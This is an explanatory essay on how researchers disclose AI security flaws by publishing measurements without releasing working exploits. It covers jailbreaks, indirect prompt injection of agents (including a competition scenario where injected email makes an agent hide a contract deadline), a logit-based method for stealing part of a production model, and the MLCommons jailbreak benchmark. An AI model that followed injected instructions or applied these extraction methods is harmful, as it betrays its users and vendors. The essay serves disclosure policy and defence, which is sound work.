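# Disclosing AI vulnerabilities by measurement without releasing working exploits

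## How security flaws are reported, and why AI flaws fit the practice badly

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in a product to the vendor that can fix it, to the organisations that run the product, and usually, eventually, to the public. Computer security researchers have done this for more than three decades, and most of their customs concern how much detail to release and when. Researchers who test AI systems have borrowed those customs. Some of them practise disclosure by measurement, in which they publish the size of a weakness and how they measured it but withhold the recipe, meaning the prompts, templates, code or procedure that would let a reader repeat the attack.

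CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, advises anyone who finds a software bug to send the vendor the exact version affected, how they found the flaw, its likely impact, and a proof of concept, which is code or input that demonstrates the exploit. The vendor runs the proof of concept and sees the flaw. By contrast, a one-line summary in the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a jailbreak drew prohibited cyber content from a model on every query the institute tested. The summary did not include how the jailbreak worked.

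### Disclosure in software

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since its founding in 1988, according to its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It receives reports, forwards them to the affected vendors, negotiates a disclosure date and publishes a note. The handbook reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and whom else to tell. Participants keep asking both until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

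CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the wide range of answers people give to those questions. At one end, everybody keeps quiet, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), hoping that attackers will not find the flaw. Data on how well this works are hard to find because outsiders cannot see the cases. Under private disclosure, the vendor warns only its own customers. Under limited disclosure, the public learns about the flaw and how to guard against it, but the finder withholds the proof of concept or other technical details to slow attackers down until a fix is out. At the other end, full disclosure means publishing all technical details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argue that it lets users defend themselves, make informed choices about products and demand action from vendors. They also argue that it lets other researchers reproduce the finding, which a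 less detailed report may not allow.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many people call this responsible disclosure, although CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* reserves that term for cases in which the finder alone sets the timetable. According to the same document, even the joint announcement at the end typically leaves out critical details like the proof of concept. Withholding the exploit is therefore not new, but disclosure by measurement is unusual in how much else the finder withholds.

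An embargo is the agreed period of silence before a flaw is published. CERT/CC set a fixed limit on its own embargoes in October 2000, when Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told the Bugtraq mailing list that the centre would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The current version, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, keeps the 45-day limit and the exceptions. Active exploitation can bring publication forward, and a repair that requires changing a standard can delay it. CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter period would not realistically help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no qualified body publishing tend to go public themselves to pressure the vendor. Elsewhere the period is often longer. CERT/CC's *Choosing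 a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range, and the Open Source Security Foundation's model *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a maximum of 90 days, or less if the maintainers release a fix sooner.

Once a flaw is public, defenders need a common name for it. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has supplied one, a unique number that the vendor or another authorised body assigns. Vulnerability databases take in the number, scanning tools draw on the databases, and administrators act on the scans. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that a patch for a flaw without a number can go unnoticed at every step. The number does not rank flaws, as speakers stressed at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), uses a flaw's characteristics to score its severity from 0 to 10.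 CVSS came some years after CVE, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) counts it among the components that people now expect in a complete CVE entry.

Some vendors also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer of money. A plain vulnerability disclosure programme instead offers recognition and some protection from legal action. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% offered bounties and 36% had no reporting channel.

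### What a proof of concept is good for

A vulnerability report is an unproven claim until someone checks it. Under CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, exploit code or steps to reproduce count in a report's favour, while missing reproduction detail, vagueness about the affected versions, and extraordinary claims without matching evidence count against it. Screenshots may support a written account but cannot replace one. By these criteria, a report that gives only a success rate is weak. However, CERT/CC also treats a report as credible if the vendor or a third-party analyst confirms the flaw, so a researcher who publishes only a number can still establish credibility by showing one of them the evidence in private.

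Developers can use the same code to test their repair, by running it against the patched version to see whether it still works. At the CVE Program's forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked finders to send a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch, so that open-source maintainers have a better start on validation and repair. A demonstration also puts pressure on the vendor, because a company can dispute a description of a flaw for months but has a much harder time disputing something its customers can run themselves.

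Attackers can also run a published proof of concept. In 2021, researchers posted one for PrintNightmare, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, on the code-sharing site GitHub before Microsoft had a working patch. Emergency mitigations followed worldwide, according to SC Media.

### Attacks on AI systems

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single one that works across a wide range of blocked requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, but they warn that a narrow jailbreak aimed at one high-risk subject can also be dangerous.

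Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and place other safeguards around it, such as safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and flags or blocks what it classes as harmful. Attackers can get past both kinds of safeguard, according to a passage reproduced in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026).

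In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The user is usually the target of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Some writers call the hidden-instruction attack "indirect prompt injection" and reserve "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in directly. According to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the root causes of flaws, indirect injection and jailbreaking may each need a different entry from the one for improperly handled prompts.

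Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, under a stated test. If *s* of *n* attempts succeed, the rate is *s*/*n*. The same jailbreak can score high or low depending on which requests the testers try, how many attempts they allow for each, and who decides whether an answer was harmful.

### Six levels of detail

CERT/CC's categories turn mostly on whether the exploit comes out. For AI flaws a finer division is useful, since so much of the dispute concerns what lies short of the exploit. A finder can release detail at any of these levels:

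1. The flaw exists. The finder names the product and states that its safeguards fail. Whether it is acceptable to admit to knowing of a flaw and give no other details is a question that CERT/CC lists among those every disclosure process has to answer.
2. Its measured size. This may be a success rate, the hours of effort an attack took or a severity score, along with the test that produced it.
3. The general class of attack. The finder might add, for instance, that the attack hides instructions in documents. Defenders then know where to look, and so do attackers.
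4. Evidence for vetted reviewers. The prompts and transcripts go to a few people under set conditions, an arrangement known as managed access, and the public gets their verdict.
5. The recipe. A competent reader can now repeat the attack, perhaps with some work.
6. A working exploit. A reader can use it as it stands.

Managed access mainly restricts who can see the details, and the reviewers may see everything. Disclosure by measurement always includes the measured size of the flaw. It may also include the class of attack and review by vetted people, without making public the instructions for carrying out the attack.

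For CERT/CC, the purpose of disclosure is to prompt action, mostly by the organisations that run the affected product, and a report with too little detail to prompt it has failed. When a vendor hosts the model itself, it makes most of the repairs and can receive the attack instructions privately. A customer who reads only a success rate can switch to another model, restrict what the system is allowed to access or monitor its output more closely, but cannot test whether any of these measures stops the attack.

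### Where AI flaws differ

Knowing about a software flaw is usually not enough to use it, because somebody has to write the exploit, and limited disclosure works by slowing that step. With a jailbreak, the prompt is often the whole exploit, so anyone who has the text can paste it in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore hold that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak before the vendor has blocked it. They would let NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but free researchers to describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a disclosure period has run out. Some attacks need more than pasted text, such as a search program or a long conversation that the attacker adapts to the model's replies. For these attacks, describing a method is still different from handing over a tool, so the argument over publishing methods still applies.

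Whether an attack on an AI model succeeds is also a matter of probability. Cattell and colleagues write that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so a reported issue has to meet some threshold of statistical validity. Users expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so one missed message isn't a flaw. Attacks on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can also work only some of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined conventional software flaws with the hijacking of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its proof of concept worked about half the time, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, five vendors gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws from their programmes.

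An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, so this is a rough guide, but a published success rate is hard to interpret unless the number of attempts is also reported.

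A measurement is therefore a proper part of an AI flaw report, though in software it would often look like an evasion. But in the spam example, Cattell and colleagues think that even thousands of missed messages may change little for the vendor, and that a report becomes valuable when it outlines an easy process for getting round the filter. Disclosure by measurement keeps that process from the public, so the vendor has to get it privately.

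A software patch generally fixes the flaw, but Cattell and colleagues explain that the remedy for a model may be to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. In vendor policies that Piao and colleagues collected, OpenAI described model safety issues as not being standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly, and Google suggested that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Under a clause in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has a specific flaw. The clause does not mention AI, but a safety classifier is arguably a form of inherently imperfect detection.

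Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, arguing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it and that some methods let defenders block a whole class from a few examples. But blocking one class leaves the others, which makes it hard to decide how long an embargo should last. Withholding a prompt until a deadline makes sense if the repair ends the danger, but if variants still work afterward, no publication date is obviously safe. Outsiders also have trouble checking old results. Users of a hosted model cannot readily see which version they have, Cattell and colleagues note, and after a successful repair the problem no longer reproduces.

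One attack may work on several vendors' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, point out that companies receiving a report do not share it by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route reports by subscription. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. Part of such a system now exists, since reports made with FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, can enter CERT/CC's own process, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

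Flaws outside AI can also affect several vendors. Meltdown and Spectre, for example, affected processors from several makers, but coordinators could work out whose products were at risk. CERT/CC describes a harder case, a weakness to misleading inputs in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The method's inventors had deployed nothing, and nobody could list the companies that had deployed such classifiers. Shared weaknesses matter when deciding what to publish, because a prompt that one vendor has blocked may still work against its competitors' models.

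Flaws are hardest to deal with in models whose weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, have been released. Anyone can download, run and alter a copy. The developer can issue a better version but cannot recall the old one, and people who run their own copy can leave off the classifier. *Policy Pulse* concluded from a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a capable Chinese model with open weights, that people who handle vulnerability reports now have to account for modified copies that nobody controls. The closest parallel in ordinary computing may be the connected household device, which sometimes needs physical replacement. CERT/CC accepts that it can be prudent to withhold a flaw that endangers lives until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems, as long as there is no sign that adversaries know of it. Patches for released weights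 reach only the people who choose to update, which attackers will not do.

### The case for treating AI flaws like any others

Some people dispute that AI flaws need separate treatment. Piao and colleagues describe a view that how a failure happens matters less than whether it breaks a security property. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it tricks a database or a language model. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argue that AI is a type of software and that its engineers must adopt identifiers such as CVE numbers. They concede that some problems are specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to make a car misread the road. But they argue that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, since an attacker who can compromise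 the underlying system doesn't need to fool the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI similarly liken bounties for bypassing AI safeguards to the disclosure that makes regular software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Vendors' policies partly support this view. Piao and colleagues found that policies put AI flaws in scope 91% of the time when they defined them by the security goal broken, such as by access to another customer's data. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three (27%) put them in scope. The researchers also found that 82% of vendors have no AI-specific policy, and they infer that most vendors think existing rules suffice. This inference is weak because more than two fifths of those vendors have no reporting channel at all and may not have considered the question.

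NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, wants CVE numbers assigned to flaws in the applications and frameworks around a model. It treats a model's susceptibility to adversarial inputs as a statistical behaviour that application designers have to contain. A CVE working group on AI has similarly told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, though its draft guidance on when to assign numbers does cover prompt injection.

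Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what counts as a security policy. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Prompt injection that sends a user's files to a stranger qualifies on any reading. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon takes nothing from the vendor or other users, and the people it may eventually harm are outside the system. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by using the broader word "flaw", which covers violations of safety policies as well as security policies.

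The outcome-oriented view seems right when an attack breaks an ordinary security property, and it is a good reason to report such attacks through existing channels. It helps much less in deciding what to publish. Even if a vendor accepts a jailbreak as a vulnerability, assigns it an identifier and pays for it, the finder still has to decide what to do with a prompt that anyone could paste into a competitor's model.

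## Model stealing and prompt injection: when to publish the method

Disclosure by measurement releases a number and withholds the method used to obtain it. In March 2024 a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead published a method for stealing part of a commercial language model and withheld a number they had obtained with that method.

### A published method and a withheld number

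At each step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. The scores therefore contain only as many independent quantities as the width, so an outsider who collects enough scores can work out the width and reconstruct the model's final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

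In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and the queries cost little. A model's width tends to increase with its total size, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret for competitive and safety reasons.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
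|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers chose not to extract the layer, to protect the weights.

According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had known the idea since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They had a working attack in November and notified vendors in December. They wrote to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several popular ones that were not, in case a variant worked there. Google changed its service after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3. Both companies restricted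 the combined use of two features, one that shows the probability the model assigns to each candidate word and another that lets customers raise or lower those probabilities. The restriction makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the second feature, so its models were not vulnerable.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They agreed and deleted the extracted data, but they published the widths of the three older models, which OpenAI had already retired. Readers have only the statement that OpenAI confirmed the withheld widths. That is fairly good evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

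About a week later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of the missing number in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had found the same weakness independently and put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their raw reading was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they preferred 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the reading up. They tested a later version of the model than Carlini and colleagues did, so the two groups may not have measured exactly the same thing. They collected their data in February, before OpenAI's fix, and OpenAI's request to a different team could not have stopped them.

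Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that the fix would work. Mapping the range of a model's possible outputs is expensive, but anyone who does it can publish the map and make later extractions much cheaper. This did not especially worry them. Customers could use the same technique to detect an unannounced change of model, and they suggested that vendors might want to leave it available for that reason.

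Withholding a measurement after publishing the method protects little, because anyone who can still run the method can produce the measurement. Publishing the measurement and withholding the method protects more, because readers can't learn how to write the prompt from a success rate. AI agents that search for attacks may reduce this advantage.

Some of the same researchers had followed a similar embargo the year before. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used prompts that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and output text it had memorised in training. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than ten thousand memorised examples, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of web text. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and published 90 days later,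 on November 28.

The embargo did not keep the exploit itself secret. In early August several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. None of them realised that the output was training data, so for most of the embargo that was the only secret. After publication, 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal, but a reporter for The Decoder seems to have still got results from a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Even when the model refused the prompt, the memorised text remained inside it, and a different prompt might extract it.

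### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini has worked on both model stealing and prompt injection. In *Why I attack* (2024), he explained how he decides when to publish, partly in answer to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose defences he had broken. Carlini favours giving the owner time to fix a flaw that is easy to patch, but thinks the case for publishing at once grows stronger as patching gets harder.

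A flaw in a website is at the patchable end, because the developers can fix it centrally and nobody can exploit it afterwards. His example from the other end is a break in AES or RSA, two of the ciphers that internet security depends on. A new cipher would not protect files that attackers have already copied, and more people would come to trust the old one each day he stayed silent. He might warn a few prominent targets first, but he would publish quickly.

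OpenAI could change its service, so both attacks on its models were embargoed before publication. Carlini treated Glaze differently. Zhao's group built this tool to add faint noise to artists' images so that AI models would learn badly from them. Artists cannot recall images they have already posted, so Carlini and his co-authors did not wait for a repair, though they sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors. Carlini also favours publishing when a flaw belongs to a new class, even if each instance can be patched. For his first research paper, he privately reported flaws in popular Chrome extensions, then published them because other developers could repeat the mistake.

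One of his own cases fits the rule poorly. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could change another student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. He classes the flaw as very patchable, but the people who built the system had left and nobody remaining could fix it. He kept quiet for four years, mainly because students had to use the system, so publicity would not have reduced the harm. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on whether people who hear about a flaw can act on the news, as an artist can by not uploading the next picture, rather than on patchability. Early publication helps when they can.

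That condition matters most when exploitation could do grave harm. Carlini grants that perhaps nobody should publish an exploit that would get someone killed, but adds that silence might lead to more deaths, and he does not resolve the question. Suppose a universal jailbreak gets several companies' models to give usable instructions for a biological weapon, and no company can block it fully. The rule, taken alone, favours immediate publication. But most of the potential victims are not customers of those companies and cannot protect themselves by changing products. Most of the damage is also still to come, because anyone who can paste the prompt is a possible new attacker. Carlini supposes that most of the damage has already happened when a cipher fails, but even that is open to doubt, because someone who has hoarded encrypted files cannot read them until he learns of the break.

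Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, come close to the opposite rule. They ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain only if an effective defence exists and is practical to adopt widely. For example, publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own. Disclosing software flaws tends to favour defenders, since patches are often quick to write and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same holds in their field. They had in mind research that people might misuse, such as text generators, but the argument applies at least as well to jailbreaks.

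They argue that publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but could not have made it. This group may be small for a difficult mathematical attack, but it includes almost everyone with an account if the attack is a prompt that works when pasted.

Carlini could reply that such secrets do not last, and the model-stealing case supports him, since a second team published within days. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that independent discovery by attackers weakens the case for secrecy, but not the excuse that another researcher will soon publish anyway. In their view, a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt.

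The disagreement shrinks if a finder can publish some details and withhold others. Carlini's strongest reason for speed is that people won't stop relying on something broken until they learn that it is broken. They need to know that the flaw exists and roughly how bad it is, but they need the method only if nobody will believe the finder without it. With a dangerous jailbreak that no one can fully block, it seems right to publish the measurement early, send the prompt to the affected vendors and have an independent tester confirm the result. Carlini's rule then determines when to announce the flaw, while how much detail to include depends on a separate judgement about harm.

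### Prompt injection as malware

Prompt injection tests the rule more often. Its consequences are usually not catastrophic, and nobody has a complete fix. Vendors nevertheless ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would a software bug. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2025) argues that this practice misleads the public.

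Bargury argues that blocking one prompt does little for users because another will appear, often on the same day. If the vendor then announces that it has fixed the vulnerability, defenders relax while the weakness remains. An attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. How much power to give the agent is therefore a design choice, and customers deserve to know what their vendor has chosen. Bargury still thinks disclosure is appropriate when a vendor has made a risky choice without noticing, but he wants the report to address the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

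He thinks single prompts are more like malware samples. Security teams quickly share each new virus publicly, "or rather its hash", so that others can recognise it. Nobody privately reports each one to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

His proposal for architecture reports is persuasive and suits disclosure by measurement. Such a report might state that an assistant reads incoming email and can send files without asking its user. Customers would learn what an intruder could do, the vendor would learn what to change, and the report would not need to include a working prompt.

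The malware comparison is weaker. Scanners can recognise an exact copy of a file from its hash, a short fingerprint that can't be used to rebuild the file. Changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, so a list of hashes would miss the reworded versions that Bargury himself expects. Defenders would need the text, which attackers need too. But if attackers can replace a blocked prompt within a day, hiding one protects very little. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how hard it is to find prompts that work.

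### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that point. It reports on a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with a $40,000 prize pool and sponsorship from the UK's AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, calls such contests a unique way to assess how AI systems hold up under adversarial pressure.

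The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used software tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on computer code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as the body of an email, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user.

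Every model failed some of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 4.8%. The rates for Anthropic's three models were 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge but different attack success rates, and the researchers think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

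The published rates divide successful attacks by all attempts, including the tries participants made before submitting an attack for judging. Across the competition, that gives 3.2%, while dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Opus 4.5's published rate was only 0.5%, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates.

The test conditions also differed from real use in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their protective filters and did not test attacks that unfold over several turns, so a customer cannot infer the rate for a deployed product from these figures.

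The ranking may also need an independent check, because Anthropic proposed the competition, employs some of the paper's authors, and made the models that did best. The organisers reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants. The two government institutes hold all the data and could recompute the results, though their staff are also co-authors.

After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. An attack that beats a well-defended model is therefore much more dangerous to publish than one that beats a poorly defended model.

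The release followed this pattern.

| Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| The public | The test software without its attack texts, plus 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation against the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
| Participating developers | The attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | The full dataset |

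The paper similarly prints short sample texts for three common strategies but only outlines the most widely applicable templates, "to prevent misuse". Some open benchmarks, by contrast, publish all their attack prompts.

Sorting attacks by whether they transfer is a sensible way to decide what to publish, and better than treating them all alike, but it has drawbacks. The 95 public attacks are a little over 1% of the successful ones and are among the weaker ones, so a defender who tests only against them will learn little about the attacks that beat strong models. A failure to transfer also depends on the particular models and runs tested. The researchers found that an attack sometimes failed when they repeated it on the same model it had beaten, so one failure on another model is modest evidence of safety. And a rule based only on closed models does not protect people who run Qwen.

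Developers may also miss attacks that would work on their models. According to the paper, a company receives attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. An attack that a participant first used against Opus 4.5 would go to Anthropic, although it would probably work on a competitor's model too. AISI and CAISI can see such overlaps and could warn the affected developers.

The results partly support Bargury. The researchers found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and they concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough. They want systems that limit what an agent may do and keep untrusted text from steering it. Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of attacks.

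But a single participant wrote all 63 attacks in that family. This is partly because the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Even so, it suggests that the most general attacks are harder to find than ordinary ones. Withholding a template that works across products could gain a vendor much more time than withholding a prompt that works once in one product, which may gain only a day.

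### Who needs the proof of concept

The competition's organisers kept nearly all the working attacks from the public. Four years earlier, however, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) had argued in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that disclosures of machine-learning flaws should make a greater effort to include exploits than disclosures of software flaws do.

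Their argument starts from how defenders learn they are exposed. A security team can usually tell whether its software is vulnerable by looking up the version number. Machine-learning systems often adapt to their users, as a phone's face recognition does, so two copies of the same model may develop different weaknesses. Trying the attack may be the only way to find out. A demonstration can also expose exaggerated claims, since many attacks that worked in a laboratory ignored practical obstacles such as changing light, additional sensors or limited access to the system.

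They also expect vendors to fix fewer of these flaws, leaving users to make more of the decisions about them. Patches for these systems often solve only part of the problem and make the system less accurate. In one competition to make image classifiers resist deceptive inputs, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and such inputs still fooled it more than half the time. They argue that customers who must live with the flaw need the information at least as much as the vendor does. They contrast this with a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is vulnerable by design, reasoning that fixing a single flaw in it brings no security benefit. Bargury starts from much the same premise as the British policy but wants the flaws made public.

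The recommendation also assumes that publishing machine-learning exploits is relatively safe because they are brittle and often fail. That was reasonable for the brief's examples, such as a painted pattern meant to hide a missile launcher from image recognition, which fails if one camera captures it from the wrong angle. The assumption fits attacks on language models poorly, because text does not depend on lighting or camera angle, and the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on other companies' models about half the time or more. Demonstrations are still needed, but there is now much less reason to think that publishing them is safe.

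A trusted tester can meet much of that need without publishing the attack, by running it for a customer and reporting what happened. In a later report on adversarial machine learning, Musser, Lohn and Dempsey urge governments to provide test beds for AI security or to enable audits. Gray Swan's offer to evaluate models against its full benchmark already works roughly this way, since whoever asks learns how often the attacks succeed without having to see them.

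This reply to Lohn and Hoffman works better for models than for the systems that customers build around them. A customer mostly needs to know whether its own installation is exposed, which a standard benchmark may not show. A hospital that has connected an agent to its patient records and messaging tools would have to either give the tester access to that system or rely on results from an invented scenario that may not resemble it.

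## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark: published scores and withheld prompts

A benchmark can help the hospital choose between models, but it cannot show whether the hospital's own installation is exposed. Whoever runs a benchmark has to decide how much of it to publish, as MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, did in October 2026 with version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report how often eight models gave unsafe answers under attack, withhold the prompts, and explain the choice item by item. Theirs is probably the most explicit written policy of disclosure by measurement.

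Unlike a bug report, a benchmark compares products in public, and it stops being a fair test once developers have seen its prompts. MLCommons therefore has two reasons to keep its prompts secret. Attackers could use them, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts without making the models safer in general. The second risk is a reason to withhold the prompts even from vendors.

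### How the test works

The test starts from 264 plain harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. All came from a practice set of about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons had already published for its ordinary safety benchmark. The researchers ran the practice prompts on twelve models, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, and ranked these by how many models answered safely. Two people then chose 24 of the top 75 in each category, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. The seeds are therefore requests that most models handle safely and a few do not, rather than a random sample of harmful requests.

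The researchers gave each model every seed as written, and then again rewritten with a jailbreak technique. They used twelve techniques from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions. For each technique, they tried several configurations on separate prompts and kept the most successful. They dropped one technique from the analysis because of a limitation in their automated judge, so the results cover eleven. Every attack was a single message.

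All eight models have open weights. Three have up to 31 billion parameters and five are larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. MLCommons chose them by number of downloads, which kept its own preferences out of the selection. It left out closed models partly to protect the prompts, since it can control what happens to the data when it tests an open-weight model. The terms of some hosted services may also forbid adversarial testing. As a result, the benchmark does not cover the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

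An automated judge made up of several language models scored the answers. It gave each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether the answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gave information that would materially help someone carry out the act. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe, although a test that only looks for words of refusal might pass it.

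### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in a model's rate of safe responses when ordinary harmful prompts are turned into jailbreaks:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate on attacked prompts

In an example from MLCommons, a model that answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. Across the eight models in version 1.0, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

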